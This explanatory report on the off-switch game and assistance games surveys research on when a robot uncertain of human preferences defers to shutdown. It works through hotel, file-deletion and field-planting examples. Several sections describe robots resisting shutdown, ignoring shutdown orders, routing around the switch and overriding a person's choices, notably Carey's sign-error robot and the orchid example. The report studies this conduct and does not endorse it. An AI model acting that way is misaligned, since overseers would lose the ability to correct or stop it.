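The proof uses the two quantities above. A rational human presses the switch if the plan would harm her and otherwise lets it proceed. The first quantity is therefore the probability that V is negative multiplied by the average size of the harm, and the second is the probability that V is positive multiplied by the average gain. Neither can be below zero, so Δ cannot be either. If V could be either positive or negative, both quantities are above zero, and so is Δ.

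Russell illustrates the theorem with a robot that works as a personal assistant to a woman called Harriet. It is considering an expensive hotel for her and doesn't know how she will weigh the comfort against the price. It thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60:

- Booking at once is worth the average, 10.
- Switching itself off, or dropping the idea, is worth 0.
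- If it explains the plan and waits, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet approves, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average. There is a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The robot gains 8 by waiting because it avoids the harm from the negative values, which make up 40 percent of the possibilities and average −20.

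Waiting also helps when the plan looks bad. If the range runs from −60 to 40, the average is −10, and a robot that couldn't ask would drop the plan, which is worth 0. If it asks, it has a 40 percent chance of making a booking worth 20 on average, so waiting is again better by 8.

The theorem applies however confident the robot is, but a more confident robot has less incentive to wait. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that the robot is 90 percent sure Harriet will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. Russell notes that a robot should ask less often if questions take up Harriet's time. In his original example, the robot should ask as long as the interruption reduces the value to her by less than 8, but in Neth's version a reduction of even 1 is enough to make it book without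 asking.

### Deference as a way of getting information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a known theorem about the value of information. Neth gives the version that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent can either choose now or first learn which of several possibilities is true. If learning is free, its expected utility is at least as high when it learns first, because it can always ignore the information and choose as it would have anyway. In the hotel example, the robot learns from Harriet's verdict whether V is negative. Without this information it would book, which would be a mistake in 40 percent of cases, so it does better by learning first.

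Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that learning changes only the agent's beliefs, which would be false if, for instance, the robot's proposal changed what Harriet wanted. Neth doubts that advanced AI systems would meet these conditions. This objection belongs with the counterexamples in the next section.

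The link to information also explains why AI researchers could ignore uncertainty about goals for so long. If a robot cannot learn more about its reward function, it can replace the possible functions with their average and behave the same way. Harriet's robot would treat the hotel as worth 10 and book it. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this shortcut is invalid when the robot may get more evidence about the true objective. A human with an off switch can provide such evidence.

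The human gives the robot a reason to wait only if her choice depends on V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider what happens if shutdown is a chance event, like a power cut. If the human lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[V], which is never more than the larger of E[V] and 0. The robot then has no positive incentive to wait, and usually has an incentive not to.

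### A robot that is certain of the reward

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of the exact value of V. If V is positive, Δ is −V × (1 − π(V)), so the robot loses whenever the human switches it off. If V is negative, Δ is V × π(V), so it loses whenever she lets it go ahead. Either way, Δ is at most zero, and it reaches zero only if she always makes the right choice. Such a robot therefore waits only for a perfectly rational human, and even then waiting is no better than acting on its own knowledge.

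The corollary concerns one incentive in one game, so it does not show that uncertainty is the only reason a robot could have to accept shutdown. Designers could also reward shutdown itself, though Soares and colleagues found difficulties with this approach.

### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. The car should clearly drive there safely. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler is unlikely to understand the problem or respond sensibly. They add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

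To study such cases, they model a *noisily rational* human, who is likely to choose correctly when much is at stake and less likely when little is. The probability that she lets the robot go ahead is

π(V) = 1 / (1 + exp(−V/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she approves a plan worth −20 about 12 percent of the time and a plan worth −1 about 48 percent of the time. As β approaches zero, she becomes fully rational. As it grows without limit, her choice becomes a coin toss.

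Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief about V follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². It then gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² × E[π′(V)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(V) is the slope of π, or how fast her chance of approving rises as the plan gets better. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, by pressing the switch when μ is positive or by letting the robot go ahead when μ is negative.

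The proof uses a standard property of the normal distribution, known as Stein's lemma:

E[V × π(V)] = μ × E[π(V)] + σ² × E[π′(V)]

The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the better alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² × E[π′(V)] − μ × (1 − E[π(V)]), where 1 − E[π(V)] is the probability that she presses. If μ is negative, the better alternative is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and μ × E[π(V)] is the expected loss from her letting the robot go ahead.

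The loss term, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. The gain term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by her responsiveness to the plan's real value. For the car with the toddler, both factors are small, since the car is fairly sure about V and the child's choice depends little on it. Δ is negative, so the car drives on. If μ is zero, the loss term disappears, and the robot waits no matter how often a noisily rational human errs, as long as her choice is not completely random.

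Whether the robot does better by waiting can depend on how confident it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot's belief about a hotel's value has a mean of 10. Harriet's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 40, and she approves if the estimate is positive. If the robot's belief has a standard deviation of 30, the gain term is 7.0 and the loss term is 4.2, so it does better by waiting. If the robot is more confident, with a standard deviation of 10, and Harriet is just as error-prone, the gain term falls to 0.9 while the loss term is still about 4.0, so it books without asking.

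A robot that bypasses Harriet in this way fails desideratum 2 on Soares and colleagues' list, because it has an incentive to prevent her from pressing the switch. In the assistance game, bypassing her is the right decision because it gives her a better expected result. Russell accepts this for a car whose two-year-old passenger wants to switch it off in the middle of the freeway. But the theorem also applies to adults, and the robot decides whether to treat Harriet like the toddler based on its own estimates of V and of her reliability.

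### How reliable Harriet has to be

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that it is often unnatural to assume normally distributed beliefs and this particular pattern of human error. They derived the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of error. This value equals the expected gain from the good plans the human approves minus the expected loss from the bad plans she approves by mistake.

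Their formula shows how reliable Harriet must be in the hotel example. If she makes the right choice with probability r, whatever the hotel's value, waiting is worth 0.6 × r × 30 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 20, or 26r − 8. Booking at once is worth 10, so the robot should wait if r is above 9/13, or about 69 percent. In Neth's version, where the robot is 90 percent sure that she will like the hotel, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 98.8 percent. That robot would still defer to a human who is always right, but not to one who is wrong one time in fifty.

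Wängberg and colleagues model an error-prone person as two rational people, one who maximises the person's utility and one who minimises it, with chance deciding which of them the robot meets. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find the minimising person implausible and object that the robot in this model never learns anybody's preferences.

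In their own version, the human first tells the robot which she prefers of several options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utility function, and the uncertainty in that estimate, from these comparisons. It can then cook a new recipe, cook the best one she already knows, or propose the new one and wait for her answer. She makes errors because she cannot reliably rank two dishes she likes almost equally.

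The main results still hold in this setting. If the human is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she makes errors of this kind, it does so only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility, so a model that produces a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, would not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that she has no incentive to lie about her preferences.

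A further difficulty arises when people have no settled preference between two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that developers of language models usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and do not let them say that the two cannot be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot then sees her as error-prone, although she has made no mistake, and has less reason to defer to her.

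### The cost of making a robot more uncertain

Since uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a modified game to test whether designers should make robots as uncertain as possible. A designer builds a robot for an unknown customer and knows from market research how the plan's value varies across customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what the plan is worth to her. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are.

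The robot's incentive to wait rises with its uncertainty, but it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what Bayes' rule, correctly applied, would give. Any further uncertainty makes it less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it must decide which one to propose. If Harriet's assistant ignored what it knew about her taste and picked from a hundred hotels at random, she could safely reject each bad proposal, but she would do better to book a room herself.

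Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They expect human oversight to become harder to preserve as the robot's decisions become more complex. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human as conditions of the deference result. Calibration is difficult to guarantee, since designers who could describe exactly how uncertain a robot should be about human preferences would already know a great deal about those preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the result may change if the robot can learn about V from sources other than the human's verdict, and a later dispute centred on this possibility.

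### The hotel decision in both models

The following comparison, which is this report's own, also uses Russell's numbers to show how the Berkeley model differs from the one Soares and colleagues used. In every case, the robot can either book the hotel at once, which is worth 10 and leaves the human no chance to press the off switch, or wait. The hotel's value serves as U_N, the utility function for normal work, and U_S is 0 after a shutdown.

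| What a press depends on | Compensation after a press | Robot's value for waiting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (probability 0.4) | None | 6 | Books at once |
| Chance (probability 0.4) | 10 | 10 | Is indifferent |
| The hotel's value to Harriet | None | 18 | Waits |
| The hotel's value to Harriet | 30 | 30 | Waits |

If the press is random, the robot learns nothing from it about the hotel, which is worth 10 on average whether or not a press occurs. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot prefers to bypass the switch. Utility indifference corrects this by giving the robot a utility of 10 after a press, the value it would have expected without a press. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, the same as booking.

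If Harriet presses only when she would dislike the hotel, an assistance-game robot values waiting at 18 and needs no compensation. If the 2015 correction term is added, a press gives the robot the value it expects from U_N when no press occurs. Harriet approves only hotels she likes, which are worth 30 on average, so this compensation is also 30. The robot then values waiting at 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 30, although Harriet can expect only 18.

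The difference arises because the compensated robot calculates as if the button will not be pressed, which also caused the trouble with the coin and the mechanical arm. It waits, as Harriet would want, but it values waiting too highly. If asking her wasted time worth 15, the assistance-game robot would book immediately, since waiting would be worth only 3. The compensated robot would still ask, because it would value waiting at 15.

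The compensated robot would also gain by making Harriet too fussy. If it persuaded her to reject every hotel worth less than 50 to her, the hotels she still approved would be worth 55 on average, so the robot would value waiting at 55. Harriet would approve only one hotel in ten, so her expected value would be only 5.5. An assistance-game robot would also value waiting at 5.5, and would not try to change her standards.

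The comparison changes if the robot is wrongly certain that the hotel is worth exactly 10 and still expects a 40 percent chance of a press. An assistance-game robot must regard any press as Harriet's mistake. It values waiting at 6 and booking at 10, so it books without asking, even if she would have refused for a good reason. The compensated robot values waiting at 10 and remains indifferent, because its compensation doesn't depend on whether it thinks she is right. In the assistance game, the influence of her press depends on the robot's beliefs about her and about V, and critics of the deference theorems looked for cases in which those beliefs are wrong.

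## Counterexamples to the deference theorems

The theorem that a robot does best by waiting for a rational human depends on several assumptions. The robot's model of the human's possible goals must include the true one, and she must choose well and know as much about the plan as the robot does. The robot must also value what it can learn from her and understand her choices correctly. Researchers have published cases in which each of these assumptions fails. In some, the robot harms the human, and in others it bypasses her and leaves her better off.

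### A sign error in the reward function

An assistance-game robot doesn't know θ, the parameter that fixes what the human values, but knows the formula that turns θ into a reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers get this formula wrong.

In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human, who knows θ, recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow her advice. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that such errors are possible.

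A faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action no matter what it learns about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever the human does.

Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the action does any damage. The faulty robot ignores the shutdown order because it values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more. The order would normally be evidence that the action is bad, but the robot's model contains no value of θ for which the action is bad, so the robot can only conclude that the human made a mistake.

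The result improves if the programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told to. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one anyway. A working robot takes her advice, which is worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0. This strategy has an expected value of 0.9.

The benefit disappears if the robot can get the same result by a route where nobody can press the switch. The faulty robot expects the human to approve of its plan but knows she occasionally makes mistakes, so it takes that route to avoid the small risk of a mistaken shutdown, and the expected value is negative again.

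Carey tried two ways of removing the incentive for this detour: a large reward for shutting down and a simple version of utility indifference. The table shows how Carey scored all the designs on four of the five 2015 desiderata. The fifth, which Carey left out, requires the agent to otherwise do its normal work.

| Design | What happens | Can the human expect a gain? | Desideratum violated |
|---|---|---|---|
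| Robot decides whether to obey | The faulty robot ignores the order | No | Shuts down when told to |
| Hard-coded shutdown, no way round the switch | The faulty robot shuts down | Yes | None |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a way round | The faulty robot takes the detour | No | No incentive to prevent a press; shutdownable subagents |
| Same, with a large reward for shutdown | Working and faulty robots both shut down | No | No incentive to cause a press |
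| Same, with compensation, if the detour costs a little | The faulty robot accepts shutdown | Yes | None |
| Same, with compensation, if the detour gains a little | The faulty robot takes the detour | No | No incentive to prevent a press; shutdownable subagents |

The detours count against the desideratum on subagents because the same game can describe a robot that removes the part of itself that carries out shutdowns. With compensation, the outcome depends on whether the detour leaves the robot slightly worse or slightly better off. Carey thinks a benefit is just as realistic, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts. Soares and colleagues had found the same weakness in the agent that left the halt feature out of its cranes.

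None of this contradicts the deference theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also named misspecification, meaning errors in the model the designers gave the robot, as future work.

A defender of assistance games could reply that the faulty robot is not uncertain enough. Suppose it gave a 10 percent probability to the formula with the opposite sign. It would begin with a 5 percent probability that the risky action causes a loss of 50. Carey's robots assume that the human picks an action at random less than 1 percent of the time, so she would rarely order a shutdown if the plan were good. Her order would raise that probability to more than 80 percent, and the robot would obey.

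This works only because the designers foresaw the error. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with all possible worlds and value functions. Designers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of serious bugs and suitable for every future situation in which the robot's values might be wrong. Carey adds that errors in the prior or the discount rate would cause similar failures.

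Carey prefers a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function and prior are badly wrong. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, so the objection is to relying on the deference theorems for shutdown rather than to assistance games in general. The theorems still apply when the robot's model includes the truth, but people most need a shutdown button when something in the system has gone wrong.

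### Humans who make bad decisions

The hotel example in the previous section showed that a robot may bypass a human who is right less than about 69 percent of the time. That figure assumes she is equally likely to misjudge good hotels and bad ones. The general analysis by Wängberg and colleagues allows different error rates for the two. The robot does better by acting at once than by waiting if

P(good) × P(she refuses, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she refuses, if bad) × average loss.

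The left side is the benefit Harriet's refusals would block, and the right side is the harm they would prevent. In the hotel example, the left side is 18 times her chance of refusing a good hotel, and the right side is 8 times her chance of refusing a bad one. If she refuses every bad hotel, the robot should bypass her only if she would refuse more than 8/18, or 44 percent, of the good ones. If she never refuses a good hotel, waiting is at least as good as booking at once, even if she approves most of the bad ones. A robot that bypasses her must therefore expect her to refuse some options that are good for her.

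*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) studies a robot that gradually infers θ from a human's orders over many rounds. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot either obeys or does something else. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model does at least as well as one that always obeys, and eventually it follows her orders only when they are the best choice. The more mistakes she makes, the more she gains from such a robot in the long run, although the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

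As in the earlier example of the car with a toddler on board, the robot's disobedience benefits the person it works for, but the benefit depends on the robot's model of that person's reward. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the human's reward was a weighted sum of several features of each action. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than the always-obedient robot.

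Suppose Harriet has a choice of three hotels, each one step more comfortable and one step more expensive than the last. She orders the middle one because it is on a quiet street. The robot's model covers only price and comfort. Whatever weights it gives them, one of the other two hotels scores at least as high as the middle one, so the robot has to treat her order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features in a robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the human's orders most probable. If its model is sound, the robot will nearly always agree with the first order it sees. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. If it would often have chosen something else, its model is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying.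 In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and the other robots did no worse.

Carey constructed a case that the test misses. The human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as one action, which the robot always carries out in the worse way. All its predictions about her seem correct, so it passes the test and keeps taking the worse action. If the better action were to shut down, the robot would ignore every order to do so.

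Defenders of assistance games can accept most of this. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". A robot that only maximises its expected reward will not do this, because it trusts its model as much as the model implies it should. The designers have to add the caution, for example through the test or by giving the robot more features than it is likely to need.

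### A robot that knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still rational and shares the robot's goal, but each can observe something the other cannot. The paper came from CHAI, and Russell co-wrote it.

In their main example, a human wants a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

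| Her version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the files stay where they are) | 5 |

Suppose the robot always asks before running the code, and the human can't tell which code the robot has. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected value of always asking is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

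They do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the robot asks about modern code, she approves if she has version 2.0 and refuses if she has version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The robot therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares her payoffs exactly and she chooses as well as she can with what she knows.

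The gain arises because the human can infer which code the robot has from whether it asks. She can do this if the robot asks only about modern code, but not if it always asks.

Giving the human more information might seem to be the obvious remedy, but it can have the opposite effect. In a second example by Garber and colleagues, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the robot's code is one of two types, A or B. Running it has these values:

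| Her version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot does best by always asking, and the expected value is 1. If she sees the full number, always asking is worth 7/6, but the robot does better by running type A at once and asking only about type B. This plan is worth 4/3 because it avoids only the worst outcome, the loss of 5. Giving her more information therefore makes the robot ask her less often. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when the robot knew less, and when it could send her a limited number of messages.

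Defenders of assistance games have a good reply when the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, because Garber and colleagues proved that she can then make every decision without loss. In the first example, she would run the code only when it suited her version, and the expected value would rise to 2. Their result also extends the original theorem, since it requires only that she knows everything the robot knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. But by the same result, the robot never needs to wait for her if it knows everything she knows. The shutdown problem mainly concerns very capable systems, which may have more sensors than their supervisors and process information much faster, so they may know a great deal that they cannot fully pass on.

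One could also reply that bypassing the switch is harmless here because it gives the human the best expected result. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. The robot may then avoid shutdown to increase a payoff that omits something important to her, which is again a misspecification problem. They leave open how often examples like theirs would arise in practice.

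### Why listening is not the same as obeying

The deference theorem resembles I. J. Good's proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Neth argues that advanced AI systems may not satisfy the conditions of that proof. Designers might want a robot to give extra weight to the worst case, but such a robot may reject free information because it could be misleading. A robot that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also reject it.

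A robot that maximises expected utility may still doubt that it will always revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because exact revision is computationally intractable in general and the robot could malfunction. Neth points out that for any such doubt, however small, there is some situation in which the robot does best by refusing to learn.

This part of the argument has less force against the original game than it may seem to. If the human is rational, waiting gives V when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, which in each case is at least as good as acting or switching off. A robot that worries about the worst case therefore has no reason not to wait, and neither does one that doubts its own reasoning, as long as the switch works automatically once the human presses it. Neth acknowledges that this condition matters. If the human's verdict does not take effect automatically, the robot has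 to decide again after hearing it, and its doubts about that later decision become relevant.

Neth's other objection, that the human's answer may be misleading, applies even if the robot meets all of Good's conditions. Alice, Neth's version of Harriet, may say yes when she means no, or the robot may mishear her. She may also lie about what she wants, deceive herself or have strategic reasons for hiding it. In Neth's version of the hotel example, the robot is 90 percent sure that Alice will like the hotel, and a 2 percent chance of a misleading answer is enough to make it book without asking.

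If the robot asks and obeys her, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.98 × 45 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 5, or about 39.7, while booking at once is worth 40. It would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself. After a refusal, it would think there was about a 16 percent chance that she really wanted the hotel. A hotel she wants is worth 45 on average, while one she doesn't want loses only 5, so booking it despite her refusal would have an expected value of about 2.8, and the robot would book the hotel regardless of her answer.

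Good's theorem implies that the robot should be willing to listen, but deferring also means giving up the option of ignoring what it hears. Listening and deferring can lead to different actions unless the human's answer is completely reliable. Neth notes that a robot that listens to Alice and then books anyway is no safer than one that never asks.

Supporters of the Berkeley approach could answer that the robot is right to book if it has good reason to be 90 percent sure. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior, but the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who could not write down the correct reward function. If they also have to choose the correct prior over human preferences, that task is presumably just as hard. A robot with a strange prior could dismiss a sincere refusal as misleading.

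They could also object to the fixed error rate. The noisily rational human in the Berkeley model makes few mistakes when a lot is at stake, so a robot would have more reason to believe her about a major plan than about a hotel. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, which people are unlikely to reject by accident. But lying and strategic behaviour need not become rarer as the stakes rise, and Neth argues that even one failure to defer could be a serious problem if its effects are irreversible.

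Neth draws a more general dilemma from these cases. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees under strong assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy, or they can make weaker assumptions that cover more systems but let them prove little. In the off-switch game, the guarantee holds if the human's answers are fully reliable. Otherwise the robot may still defer in most cases, but how often depends on its prior and on how reliable it estimates her answers to be.

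### When the human cannot make herself understood

In all these games, the human can object directly to the robot's plan, but in many shared tasks she can only act and hope that the robot understands what she is trying to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a rational human with the same goal as the robot cannot stop it from building the wrong thing. The paper uses "corrigible" more narrowly than usual, to mean that the human can steer the robot towards any of her possible goals in time.

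A human and a robot are building a structure from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human will add one more, then the robot will add one. The human wants a structure that needs two more blocks at the side. The alternative structure needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that she acts as if she were alone. If she wanted two side blocks, she would certainly place hers at the side. If she wanted the rival structure, either position would do, so she would place it at the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants two side blocks. After she places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

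b / (b + (1 − b) × 0.5) = 2b / (1 + b).

This probability is below one half whenever b is below one third. If b is 0.2, for example, the probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot still thinks the rival structure is more likely and puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the rival structure and puts its block at the side. Both moves end in the rival structure. Believing that she is more rational would not change the robot's mind, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

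This example shows that a human's choices can fail to correct a robot even when she is rational, shares its goal and is using the only moves she has. It is not strictly a counterexample to the off-switch theorem, because she can never approve or reject the robot's block.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix the problem by having the robot assume that the human chooses her move partly to inform it. They start with the ordinary robot but suppose it sometimes makes mistakes. A human who wants the rival structure should then prefer to put her block on top, because this makes the robot certain of her goal and so less likely to err. With b at 0.2 and a moderate amount of noise in the robot's choices, this move is worth about 1.76 to her, compared with 1.32 for a block at the side. A human who wants two side blocks still has to place hers at the side. The improved robot reasons this through, so it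 takes a side block to mean two side blocks and a top block to mean the rival structure. It can then build what she wants, however unlikely it first thought that goal was.

They prove that this method gives the best possible result in games where every possible goal has at least one move that signals it and no other goal, and where sending the signal does not leave the human worse off. The method is also fast, since its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of each player's actions. They have not yet extended it to cases where one move is best for several goals. The evidence so far consists of proofs and calculations for the block example, without human participants.

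The repair works well if the human considers how the robot will interpret her moves, and it shows that the failure came from the robot's interpretation and not from the assistance game itself. But people may not behave this way. Suppose that b is 0.2, that 20 percent of people do want two side blocks, and that people place their blocks without thinking about the robot. The ordinary robot always builds the rival structure, which is what 80 percent of them want. The improved robot satisfies everyone who wants two side blocks, but only half of those who want the rival structure, because it misunderstands the half who happen to place their block at the side. It therefore builds the right structure for only 60 percent of people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to such concerns that their robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so leaves them more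 control over the outcome. To use that control, people have to learn how the robot interprets their moves.

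## The dispute over what happens once the robot has learned all it can

A robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask a human, but also to find out the answer itself and then stop asking. Soares and colleagues illustrated an early version of this problem when they rejected uncertainty about the utility function as a solution.

Their example is an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It doesn't know what satisfies people, and its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction. It still resists being turned off, because that would stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake was to equate what they wanted with internal satisfaction, and nothing the agent learns about drugs will correct that.

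Soares and colleagues call this example overly simplistic, and it fits the robot in an assistance game badly. The agent with the drugs is certain of its final goal and unsure only how to achieve it, whereas the robot is unsure what the human values, so her protest is evidence about the goal itself.

### Why learning first can beat deferring

Yudkowsky extended the objection to Berkeley-type robots in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. The entry describes the state of research in 2017. The problem is that an agent uncertain of its goal may do better by learning all it can and then acting than by deferring.

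An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. Harriet, who owned the robot in the hotel example, has bought a field and wants to plant something there. The robot thinks she wants an orchard, a vegetable garden or a wildflower meadow, each with a probability of one third. The right planting is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. The robot can choose among three policies:

- It can plant at once. It has to guess, so this is worth 1/3. Giving each option a third of the field is worth no more.
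- It can let Harriet switch it off and plant the field herself. She knows what she wants but is a worse gardener than the robot, so this is worth 0.6.
- It can keep her from the switch, watch her for a month and then plant. It expects to identify her wish with 99 percent reliability, and the delay costs 0.01, so this is worth 0.98.

If the robot had only the first two policies, it would let Harriet switch it off, because she would at least plant the right thing. Her advantage grows with the number of possibilities. With twenty possibilities instead of three, planting at once would be worth only 1/20, so the robot would defer to Harriet even if she were a very poor gardener.

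Yudkowsky accepts this part of the case for deference, and he accepts that a move towards the switch is evidence. If the robot has started on an orchard when Harriet runs for the switch, it can rule out the orchard and divide the field between the other two options. That is worth 1/2, still less than 0.6. But watching first is worth 0.98, and the robot can watch only if it stays on. It can make this comparison before it has learned anything, because it can already predict that it will know her wish in a month.

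Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the conclusion of the off-switch paper. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch. They write that if the robot has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* includes the absence of other sources among its conditions for the deference result.

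The example is consistent with the deference theorem. Suppose the robot's plan in the off-switch game is to watch for a month and then plant. Whichever of the three options Harriet wants, the robot expects this plan to be worth 0.38 more to her than a shutdown. Under the theorem, the robot has a positive incentive to wait for her verdict only if the plan might be worse for her than a shutdown, and its model rules this out. It is therefore indifferent between asking and going ahead if it thinks she never makes mistakes. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will press the switch by mistake, asking is worth 0.342 and going ahead 0.38, so it goes ahead without asking.

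Yudkowsky considers making the robot believe that it cannot learn Harriet's wish by watching her, and finds that this repair would remove its reason to defer. The robot values a shutdown at 0.6 only because it expects her to plant what she wants, and if what she plants depends on what she wants, the robot can learn her wish by watching. If she would instead plant the same mixture whatever she wanted, because it is fairly good in every case, her behaviour would reveal nothing, but the robot could probably plant a better mixture. If no evidence could ever settle the question, the robot would average the candidate goals and pursue that average as a fixed goal.

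### When the true goal is not on the list

If Harriet wants one of the three options, the robot helps her by guarding the switch, since she can expect 0.98 instead of 0.6. Now suppose rare orchids grow in the field and she wants to keep it as it is. A shutdown is then worth 1 to her, and any planting is worth 0.

| Robot's policy | What the robot expects | What Harriet gets if she wants to keep the field |
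|---|---|---|
| Plant at once | 0.33 | 0 |
| Let Harriet switch it off | 0.6 | 1 |
| Watch for a month, then plant | 0.98 | 0 |

The robot's calculation is the same as before, because none of its candidate goals involves leaving the field alone. It watches her kneel in the long grass, concludes that she wants a meadow, and ploughs up the orchids to sow one. Like Carey's robot with the sign error, it has to treat her protests as mistakes.

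How much this matters depends on how likely the list is to be wrong and how bad the result would be. With the values in the table, Harriet would do better to switch the robot off if the chance that her real wish was missing from the list were above about 28 percent. If the table valued the loss of the orchids at −100, the threshold would fall to about 0.4 percent.

In Arbital's general version, T is the goal a robot would have after taking in all the evidence it could reasonably get. The robot averages over any uncertainty that remains, so it behaves like one with the fixed goal T, and a robot intelligent enough to foresee this behaves that way from the start. People have little need for an off switch if T is close to what they value, but if T is far from it, the robot has the same reasons to resist shutdown as the robot that was certain it should fetch coffee.

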